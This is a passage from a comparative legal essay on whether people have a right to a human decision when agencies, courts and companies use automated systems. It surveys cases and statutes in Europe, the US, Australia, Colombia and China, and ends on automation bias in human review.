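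The line German law draws doesn't neatly separate easy questions from hard ones. Germany's trade code requires authorities to close a business if its owner is "unreliable" and the public needs protection. Deciding whether someone is unreliable can take a lot of judgment. But German courts review such findings in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment, and it has no discretion once the conditions are met. The wording of section 35a would therefore let the legislature hand this decision to software.

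Under a separate rule for tax offices, software may assess a return unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. Taxpayers can give such a reason by writing something in a text box provided for the purpose.

### France requires rules that officials control

In 2018 a group of French senators challenged a law that let agencies make decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation, and that nobody would know which rules a self-learning algorithm had used to reach a decision.

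The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 12 June 2018. It reasoned that an agency has not abandoned its power if the software applies rules and criteria that the agency set in advance. But it relied on several safeguards:

- The agency must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they ask, explain its main features. If a legally protected secret prevents this, the agency may not rely on the algorithm alone.
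- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.
- People must be able to appeal to the agency, which may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm.
- Officials must understand the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person concerned.

The Council concluded from the last of these that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. It relied on the guarantee of rights in the Declaration of 1789 and on the constitutional rules about who may make regulations, not on dignity.

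An agency could use a neural network despite the ban on self-learning algorithms if it trained the network once, then froze and approved it, because the network would no longer revise anything. The agency would still have to explain the results, which may be the bigger obstacle. When members of the Assemblée nationale proposed spelling out the duty to explain, they said they wanted to stop agencies from using algorithms that the agencies could no longer control or explain, and they gave deep learning as an example.

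French law would treat the late claims differently from German law. The agency could decide in advance that a hospital stay of ten days excuses a late claim, and let software apply that rule. This is cheaper for the agency, but a claimant who was late because her house burned down would get an automated refusal, and would reach a person only if she appealed.

French agencies also have wider duties of openness. According to *France* (2026), a survey of French law on automated administration, a 2016 statute treats public algorithms as administrative documents, so anyone can ask for the rules behind them. But the strictest conditions apply only when the algorithm decides alone. The Défenseur des droits (2025), France's official defender of citizens' rights, reports doubts about how much people contribute to decisions that agencies describe as "partially automated". Some complaints it received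 concern Affelnet, which allocates school places.

### Italy's teachers

In 2015 Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to schools. Some experienced upper-secondary teachers had to teach younger pupils, in subjects they had never taught, hundreds of kilometres from home. A few weeks later, lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted near home. The ministry gave no reasons, and no official had looked at the individual cases.

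The teachers won in April 2019. In judgment no. 2270 (2019), the Consiglio di Stato, or Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, praised automation for repetitive work because software is fast and avoids the negligence or malice of officials. But the court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, which citizens and judges must be able to understand. The results looked irrational, but the ministry's inability to show how the algorithm had assigned the posts was enough by itself to invalidate the procedure.

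The court took a position on discretion similar to Germany's. An agency cannot delegate discretion to software. It must exercise that discretion when it designs the system, by providing a reasonable solution for every possible case, "even the most improbable". No designer could fully meet that standard. The agency in the earlier rent support example would have failed it because it forgot about frozen bank accounts.

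Eight months later the same section of the court changed its position. In a case about teachers' transfers, a lower court had ruled for the teachers because an unknown algorithm had replaced all administrative activity. In its *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472*, the Council of State upheld the result on different grounds. It saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion, and it rejected the lower court's allusions to Orwell, asking for an approach that was "not emotional".

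The court set two minimum guarantees. The agency must make the algorithm's criteria fully knowable, even if the software company wants to keep them confidential. The decision must also be attributable to the authority with the legal power to make it, and that authority must be able to check the result. Drawing on Article 22 of the GDPR, the court added a principle of non-exclusivity, which requires that a person be able to check, confirm or refute the automated decision.

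That principle comes closest to a right to a human decision, but the teachers won because the ministry had again failed to explain its algorithm. Lower courts have ruled on the same ground. Chambers' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania, Naples* describes a 2022 ruling that annulled a decision whose method was explained only as a "new algorithm".

Legislation has since strengthened the legal basis for the Italian principles. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, explain that the 2023 public procurement code reflects the case law and does not exclude AI from discretionary decisions. Under the general AI law of September 2025, agencies may use AI to support their decisions, but a person remains solely responsible for them.

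### A duty to keep listening

Lord Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, notes that English public law developed around individual human officials, who had to account for their decisions in court. Under one of its rules, officials must not fetter their discretion by adopting a policy so rigid that it decides every case in advance.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970). The Board could give grants for industrial equipment, but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company. It held that the Board could have such a policy, even one precise enough to call a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and found that the Board had listened.

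The agency with the late claims could therefore program a rule about hospital stays, but it couldn't let the software turn away the woman whose house burned down without considering her reason. This limit again rests on legality, because Parliament gave the agency a choice and the agency may not give it up. The rule also applies to a human clerk who recites the policy and ignores the letter.

It is less clear that a human must read the letters, since an agency could let a language model read them and make exceptions. A lawyer might object under another old rule, which requires an authority to exercise its powers itself rather than delegate them. Courts let a minister's officials act in the minister's name, but software is not an official. Parliament could pass a short provision allowing software to act in the same way.

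### Pintarich and the letter nobody decided to send

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich received a letter from the tax office saying that he could settle his debt, including interest, with a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid. The tax office then told him he still owed interest. An officer had entered details into a template that produced the letter, and the tax office maintained that nobody had decided to waive the interest.

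In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no one had reached the conclusion it expressed. There was therefore no decision, and the tax office could demand the interest. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

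In *Pintarich*, a citizen relied on an official letter, but the state avoided being bound by it on the ground that no one had thought about it. The case is sometimes cited as support for human decision-making because it makes human thought part of the definition of a decision, but that requirement hurt the citizen. The same reasoning could make an automated refusal harder to challenge, since Australian courts often review "decisions", and a refusal that no one considered might not be one. Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now work, and worried about the uncertainty for people who receive such letters.

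The majority in Pintarich called the facts unusual, and it interpreted the word "decision" without laying down a constitutional principle. Australian statutes on migration and social security already treat a computer's output as an official's decision. This protects people from later being told that an automated output was not a decision, as happened in Pintarich, but it does so by removing any requirement that a person decide.

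### Sentencing and juries in the United States

Eric Loomis, whose COMPAS risk score was mentioned earlier, had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. He argued that the score violated his right to due process because he couldn't check its accuracy while the developer kept its method secret, because it described groups rather than him, and because it took his sex into account.

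In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let Loomis's sentence stand. It held that judges may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. A judge who consults a score must give independent reasons for the sentence. The court also required the reports that judges receive to carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies found the tool overstated the risk from minority offenders. The judge who sentenced Loomis had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

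The values at stake in *Loomis* were accurate information and individualised sentencing. The court accepted that the tool could identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person, and it relied on the judge to assess the individual defendant. It required much less transparency than the Italian court did. It was enough that Loomis could check his answers to the questionnaire, although he couldn't see how the tool weighed them. The Italian judges nevertheless cited *Loomis* as an example of their principle of non-exclusivity.

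Loomis might have had a stronger claim to human judgment if he had gone to trial. The Sixth Amendment gives people accused of serious crimes the right to a jury, and the Supreme Court has refused to weigh this right against accuracy. A judge may not direct a jury to convict, however overwhelming the evidence. In *Erlinger v. United States* (2024), a judge had found that a man committed several burglaries on separate occasions, which raised his minimum sentence to 15 years. The Court held that a unanimous jury had to decide whether the occasions were separate, even if the answer seemed obvious. Presumably the Court would also not let a program replace the jury, even if the program was right 99.9 per cent of the time.

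This is the strongest protection of human judgment in any of these legal systems, and it does not depend on whether the decision involves discretion. Whether two burglaries happened on the same day is a question of fact, which section 35a would allow software to decide. The Court's reasons are mostly historical and political. Juries restrain prosecutors and judges and let ordinary citizens share in the power to punish, a value close to the role reversibility discussed earlier.

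The right to a jury trial covers few of the decisions that software now makes. Most American defendants plead guilty, and a judge can usually choose a sentence within the legal range without a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court extended the right to people the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine for fraud, but it left in place agencies' long-standing power to decide matters such as immigration and public benefits. People in those proceedings depend on the more flexible due process rules of *Goldberg* and *Mathews*.

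### Rules for judges who use AI

Judges now use language models, and some courts and legislatures have limited how they may do so. In January 2023, a Colombian judge included answers from ChatGPT in a ruling that ordered a health insurer to cover an autistic child's treatment without charging fees. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024. It found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. But it held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges must disclose how they use it and check its output. It also ordered the judiciary's governing body to issue guidelines, which it did that December.

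The Colombian court relied partly on the right to one's "natural judge", meaning the judge whom the law has designated in advance. This right, which Bremen's constitution also contains, was meant to stop rulers from picking a friendly court for a particular defendant. The Colombian court treated it as also excluding a machine, and named the non-substitution of human rationality among its principles. So this ruling does rest partly on personhood, although the result depended on whether the judge consulted the chatbot before or after deciding. A litigant would find it hard to prove that a judge had consulted it before deciding.

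Galetta and D'Ancona report that Italy's AI law of 2025 always requires judges to make all decisions on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. Courts may use AI to organise their services, simplify judicial work and handle administrative tasks. This separation may be hard to maintain in practice, since a program that summarises 3,000 pages of evidence also influences how the judge assesses it.

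In July 2025, India's Kerala High Court adopted a policy that forbids judges in the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. Judges who break it may face disciplinary action. Such rules govern judges' conduct, but they don't clearly give the losing party a right to a new hearing.

### What the rules protect

| Rule or ruling | What a person must do | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
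| Bremen, Article 12 | Nothing specific | Personhood |
| Germany, section 35a | Decide where the law leaves discretion | Legality |
| France, 2018 | Control and explain the algorithm, and take part in deciding appeals | Legality and transparency |
| Italy, April 2019 | Set rules that people can understand | Transparency |
| Italy, December 2019 | Be able to overrule the software | Transparency and responsibility |
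| *British Oxygen* | Listen to new arguments | Legality |
| *Pintarich* | Reach a conclusion | The legal meaning of "decision" |
| *Loomis* | Have independent reasons for the sentence | Due process |
| US jury right | Find the facts needed to convict | Limits on state power |
| Colombia, T-323 | Reason and decide | Due process and personhood |

Few of these entries rest on personhood. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, take Bremen's Article 12 as their motto and argue that European limits on automated decisions express the idea that human beings and their dignity should outrank machines and economic efficiency. That idea may well have inspired the limits. But Celeste and De Gregorio also point to the rule of law and due process, and those values have decided the cases. The French and Italian judges could have invoked dignity but didn't need to. German courts can apply the object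 formula, yet the test in section 35a is whether a decision involves discretion.

Judges had good reasons to prefer the older doctrines. A court that annuls a decision because nobody can explain it doesn't have to settle what dignity is, and the agency learns what to fix. But the agency can fix it with better software, so people who want a human decision may still not get one. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, thinks American administrative law could accommodate a largely automated government. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. This comparison works less well for deciding whether refusing a late claim would be unfair, because there is no agreed answer to check the software against. Coglianese wants the law to preserve people's chances to deal with a human being,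 but he presents this as a matter of empathy that agencies will need encouragement to provide.

Discretion is also hard to use as a dividing line. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that it is almost impossible to separate true discretion from the many other ways legal language leaves things open. Programmers have to interpret the law when they turn it into code, so their choices enter even a system that supposedly makes none. And an official who formally has discretion may be unable to repeat the software's search of several databases, which leaves little to do except press the button. Galetta and Hofmann would rather ask whether automation helps an agency perform better, and insist on detailed reasons. This is a fair criticism of a rule that looks only at a statute's wording. Still, an official and a claimant can both recognise the difference between "must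 pay" and "may accept", so the distinction can be useful in clear cases even if others are hard to classify.

The rule of law can require a person to exercise judgment, but it can also require rules that limit that judgment. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, which Sales describes, the English Court of Appeal ruled against a police force that scanned crowds with facial recognition, partly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

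A more serious weakness is that lawmakers can remove the discretion. Britain's main welfare payment, Universal Credit, falls when a claimant earns more in a month. Regulations counted wages in the month they arrived so that software could do the calculation. If 1 June was a Sunday, a worker normally paid on the 1st might get her June wages on 30 May, and the software would record two salaries for May and none for June. Officials had no discretion to correct this. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the arrangement was irrational, despite the argument that automation needed simple inputs.

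The claimants could win because ministers had made the rule in regulations, which English courts may strike down as irrational. If Parliament had put the same rule in an Act, the court could not have struck it down as irrational. The agency with the late claims might likewise be tempted to ask the legislature to replace "may accept a late claim" with a list of three acceptable excuses. Neither section 35a nor the rule against fettering would then require anyone to read the letter about the fire.

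## What rights against automated decisions do statutes and treaties grant?

Data protection law may do more for the woman whose house burned down, because it applies whether or not the agency has discretion. Article 22 of the GDPR gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects her, as a refusal of benefits does. But the article makes an exception for decisions authorised by national law, so the legislature that wrote the list of three excuses could also authorise the software if it added "suitable" safeguards. Those safeguards might include having a person read her letter, but that person would still have to apply the same list.

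### From a French scandal to the GDPR

In March 1974, *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to a commission of inquiry and then to the law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and liberties. The law opened by declaring that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty.

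Article 2 of that law barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Agencies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for their assessment. Article 3 let people find out and dispute the reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against them. The ban on courts using these profiles is still part of French law, so a French judge presumably could not have based Eric Loomis's sentence even partly on his COMPAS score.

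Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the weaker rule to all EU members. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate someone's personal qualities, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission had explained in 1992 that a computer's output looks so objective that officials may give it too much weight and stop taking responsibility.

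Article 15 had little effect. In 2001 the legal scholar Lee Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, because it depended on several conditions and did not apply if any one of them was missing. Member states also disagreed about what it required. Under Britain's Data Protection Act of 1998, individuals had to demand in writing that an organisation not make decisions about them solely by computer. The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, and its Article 22 replaced Article 15.

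### Why Europe and not the United States?

In *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), Meg Leta Jones, an American scholar of technology law, argues that European lawmakers saw fully automated treatment as a threat to a person's dignity, and so gave people a right to have a human involved. American lawmakers, in her account, tended to see computers as fair and objective, so they encouraged automation.

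The rules under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 let a lender include an applicant's age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system doesn't count old age against anyone. They give a loan officer who relies on personal judgment less freedom to consider age. The drafters trusted the formula more than the officer because officers had been turning people away out of prejudice.

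The contrast Jones describes isn't complete. In 1992 the Commission was partly worried about officials deferring to machines, which is a concern about bad decisions as much as about dignity. And in 1988 the US Congress barred federal agencies from cutting someone's benefits because of a computer match until the agency had independently verified the information and given the person a chance to contest it. But the US law still roughly fits the contrast, because Congress wanted to prevent mistakes, and an agency with a perfect matching program would have had no other reason to involve anyone.

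### What Article 22 covers

The word "solely" excludes any decision in which a person took a real part. Guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

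The decision must also have a legal effect or "similarly significantly" affect the person. Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing someone a job interview does not, since nobody is entitled to an interview, but it can affect their life just as much. The GDPR's preamble gives online credit refusals and automated recruitment as examples. Film recommendations and most targeted advertisements fall outside the article.

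An organisation may then automate the decision in three situations:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent.** The person has explicitly agreed.

Consent has to be freely given, which makes it hard for an employer or a benefits agency to rely on. Few people can realistically refuse when a job or next month's rent depends on agreeing.

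An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards come closest to a right to a human decision, but they apply only after the decision and only to people who ask. If the organisation relies on a law, that law determines the safeguards. The preamble recommends human intervention in those cases too, but it isn't binding.

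### A prohibition or a right to object?

Lawyers argued for years about whether Article 22 forbids automated decisions or only lets people object to them. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people, none of the exceptions applies, and 300 people object. If the article is a prohibition, the lender has broken the law 10,000 times, and a regulator can act before anyone complains. If it is a right to object, the lender has to reconsider only the 300 cases.

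Luca Tosoni defended the second reading in 2021. Article 22 speaks of a "right" and appears in the chapter on rights that people exercise by making requests. The EU directive on police data, passed on the same day as the GDPR, says that such decisions are to be "prohibited" unless a law authorises them. This suggests that Article 22 would have used similar wording if it had been meant as a prohibition.

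On the other side, the consent exception makes little sense if the article only allows people to object, because someone who doesn't object has no need to consent. A right to object would also add little to the safeguards, which already let people ask for a human. As Huq points out, people assert their rights erratically, so a right to object would mostly protect those with the knowledge and confidence to use it.

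In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, which nobody has to invoke individually. The exceptions weaken this protection, because once one of them applies, a person who wants a human involved still has to ask.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

That ruling came in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the first case in which the Court interpreted Article 22. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused an applicant known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the data secret. It said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

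On 7 December 2023 the Court rejected this defence, which the Home Office also used for its visa tool. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to the refusal of a consumer loan.

The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it because it would not have made a decision.

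Palmiotto found that most systems in use leave a person formally in charge, and the ruling covers some of these. But the Court didn't define "draws strongly". If a bank refused 196 of 200 applicants with low scores and 240 of the 800 others, a low score would almost always prevent a loan, even though a good score wouldn't guarantee one. The 200 low scores would then surely count as decisions. The answer would be much less clear if loan officers approved 70 of the 200 after talking to them.

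The test also measures how often lenders follow the score, which is different from whether they think about each case. A loan officer might study every file carefully and still agree with an accurate score 98 per cent of the time. Her decisions would be human, but a court that saw only the figures could conclude that she had drawn strongly on the score.

A credit agency whose score counts as a decision needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception would be hard for SCHUFA to use, because the applicant's contract is with the bank. A German statute on scoring might have served as authorisation, but the Court seriously doubted that it complied with EU law and left the German court to decide.

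### Dun & Bradstreet and the duty to explain

People can't contest a score they don't understand. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because CK had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. CK relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, and the dispute was then about what information would be enough.

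On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a refused customer might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer.

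This goes further than Vredenburgh's proposal for a general description of the rules, because it concerns what happened to one person's data. An explanation of a language model's answer would not meet the "actually applied" requirement if it left out something that changed the answer, as with the loan applicants' religion.

Dun & Bradstreet had also pleaded trade secrecy. The Court held that a firm making this objection must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't automatically give trade secrets priority. According to the Court, the explanation is meant to let CK use the safeguards in Article 22, including human intervention, though a human doesn't have to write it.

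### Britain reverses the rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means without meeting one of the three exceptions, though they still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

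The safeguards apply to all significant automated decisions. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. So a British applicant refused by a lender's software has much the same rights as a French one, but the British lender no longer has to justify automating the decision.

The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which brings the regulators' guidance into the statute. But it lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful. A government could use this power to declare that a quick look at the screen is enough, or to rule that out.

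### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own changes as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It wanted to replace the right in Article 22 with a statement that a significant decision may be based solely on automated processing only where one of the three exceptions applies. In form this was still a ban with three exceptions, although AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a move away from a general ban. The new wording would also have ended the old dispute over whether Article 22 is a ban or a right to object, because "may … only where" can hardly describe the latter.

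The important change was to the contract exception. An organisation could use it "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". In a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, the Court of Justice interpreted a similar phrase elsewhere in the GDPR strictly, holding that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable and there is no workable, less intrusive alternative. On that reading, a bank that receives 300 loan applications a week and could employ people to read them would struggle to show that it needs to leave the decision to software. Under the Commission's wording, it would not matter that people could do the job.

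In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects that automation could then become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. Her objection is sound for the first decision, since a bank could design its service around software and then use that design to justify the automation. But the Commission kept the safeguards, so a refused applicant could still ask for a person, though she would lose the chance of having one from the start.

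### What the Council did with it

The Commission's proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed the Council's first compromise draft, from February 2026, which dropped the proposed change to Article 22 entirely. A milder version of the change returned in April. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council's presidency explains that several governments had asked for a text that preserved the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the language of rights.

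The Council of the EU's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and leaves the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged. It also keeps the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. But recital 38, in the preamble, retains the Commission's idea that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also have taken it.

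The idea has less force in the preamble but can still do harm, because courts use recitals to interpret a law, though a recital can't override an article. Either side could win a case in which a bank cites recital 38 and an applicant replies that the word "necessary" in the article hasn't changed since the Court read it strictly.

The wording from May probably survived in the negotiating position that governments agreed on 21 October, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That wording keeps the right intact and makes the contract exception easier to use. A presidency note of 11 June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists no further changes to Article 22 or recital 38. Two summaries of the October position, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data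 protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, list its main amendments to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. The earlier drafts aren't a certain guide, though, because the October text contains an article on using personal data for AI that the June draft had left out, according to the privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026).

Parliament had not adopted a position when White wrote on 22 October, and negotiations can't begin until it does. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft proposed. Until both institutions agree on a text, the 2018 version of Article 22 remains the law.

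### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to many decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR misses because a person took part. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

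These duties concern how to build and run a system. They don't give a rejected job applicant the right to have anyone reconsider her case. They also don't require a person to look at every output, since someone can oversee a system by monitoring its overall results.

Article 86 gives her a right, but only to an explanation. If an organisation relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects her, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if a recruiter made the final choice. It would have helped Kyle Behm, who knew only that he had scored "red".

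Most of these rules do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as their start date. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the EU adopted the AI part of the omnibus package on 29 June 2026, postponing the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so people may find it hard to use before that date.

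A company whose system belongs to one of the listed fields can also avoid the duties by concluding that the system performs only a minor task and so isn't high-risk. The Commission had proposed that such companies no longer have to register their systems in a public database. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final deal, reports that Parliament and the Council restored the duty to register and that companies must still document their reasoning. Systems that profile individuals, which should include most scoring systems, don't qualify for the exemption.

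The EU has gone much further for platform workers. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app, such as a delivery rider. This is a full right to a human decision, because it applies before the decision takes effect and the worker doesn't have to ask. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a review of other important decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that weakening the GDPR could still hurt these workers by making it harder for them to get the information and evidence they need.

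### Convention 108+, China and American states

The main treaty on data protection is the Council of Europe's Convention 108, which countries outside Europe can also join. A modernised version from 2018, Convention 108+, gives everyone the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It also lets people learn the reasoning behind the processing. By late 2025 it was a few countries short of the 38 ratifications it needs to take effect.

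The treaty gives people a right to be heard more than a right to have a human decide. In 1978 or even 2018, taking someone's views into consideration practically required a person. A language model that reads a tenant's letter and changes its recommendation might now satisfy the treaty's wording, although the drafters probably didn't have that in mind.

China's Personal Information Protection Law grants a right that people must invoke. Article 24, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and forbids companies to use them to charge customers unreasonably different prices. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. As written, this right is simpler than Article 22 of the GDPR and in one respect stronger, because it has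 no exception for contracts. It is much less clear how far people can use it against the Chinese state.

The United States has no general federal right of this kind, but some states have begun to create one. Virginia's privacy law lets consumers opt out of profiling that contributes to decisions about matters such as housing, loans and jobs. Minnesota's, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of such profiling and ask what led to it and what they might have done to get a different decision. If the data were wrong, they can have the decision reconsidered.

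California has the most detailed rules. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about consumers, tenants or workers must give notice beforehand, explain on request how the technology was used, and usually let people opt out. A business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Further exceptions apply to some hiring and work decisions.

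The California rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the definition of a human decision that this subject needs, and clearer than the EU's "solely". But a landlord who has a trained employee check each refusal owes applicants neither the notice nor the opt-out, so the applicants' protection depends on how well that employee checks.

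## Does human review protect what the right is meant to protect?

If a landlord's software rarely makes a mistake, the employee who checks its refusals will rarely find one, and after a few months she may stop looking. This tendency to accept a machine's answer because the machine is usually right is called automation bias. It is a problem for any law that relies on human review, in which a person examines the software's result and can change it.

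### Why better software gets less scrutiny

In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. A benefits officer can make the same mistake by confirming an automated refusal when a payslip in the file shows that it is wrong.

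Reviewers are usually right to trust a reliable machine, so it is hard to train them out of the habit. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each refusal will, on average, encounter a wrong one every two and a half hours if 10 per cent are wrong, but only every 25 hours if 1 per cent are. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned in a speech in November 2026 that automation bias becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more reliable, and that the human reviewer could gradually become a rubber stamp.

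Better software also creates a problem for an officer who stays alert, because she makes mistakes too. Suppose she reverses half of the wrong refusals and 2 per cent of the correct ones.

| | 10% of refusals wrong | 1% of refusals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong refusals she corrects | 50 | 5 |
| Correct refusals she reverses | 18 | 20 |
| Mistakes after her review | 68 | 25 |

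Her review removes 32 mistakes with the worse software but adds 15 with the better software. It makes no difference to the total number of mistakes when about 4 per cent of the refusals are wrong. A 2024 review of 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found a similar pattern. Combining human judgment with AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

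The table is unfair to the officer because it counts all mistakes as equally bad. Wrongly paying someone costs the agency some money, while wrongly refusing someone may make them lose their home. She would also do better if she reviewed only the refusals that applicants contested. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants contest the better software's refusals, including 8 of the 10 it wrongly refused. She would correct 4 of those 8 refusals and wrongly reverse about 1 other, with a twentieth of the work, but the two wrongly refused applicants who didn't object would still get nothing.

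In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow an AI system's advice least when it would help them most. This failure is the opposite of automation bias, but one reviewer can suffer from both. Himmelreich draws the more radical conclusion that decision-makers who recognise their tendency to misjudge difficult cases should commit in advance to defer to the AI. His advice makes sense if the only aim is accuracy, but an officer who has promised to defer can't give an applicant a real hearing.

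### Experiments on reviewers

Lawmakers long assumed that people could oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the public policy scholar Ben Green (2021) surveyed some 40 policies that relied on human oversight and found evidence that people could not do what the policies required. He also argued that the policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms caused. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

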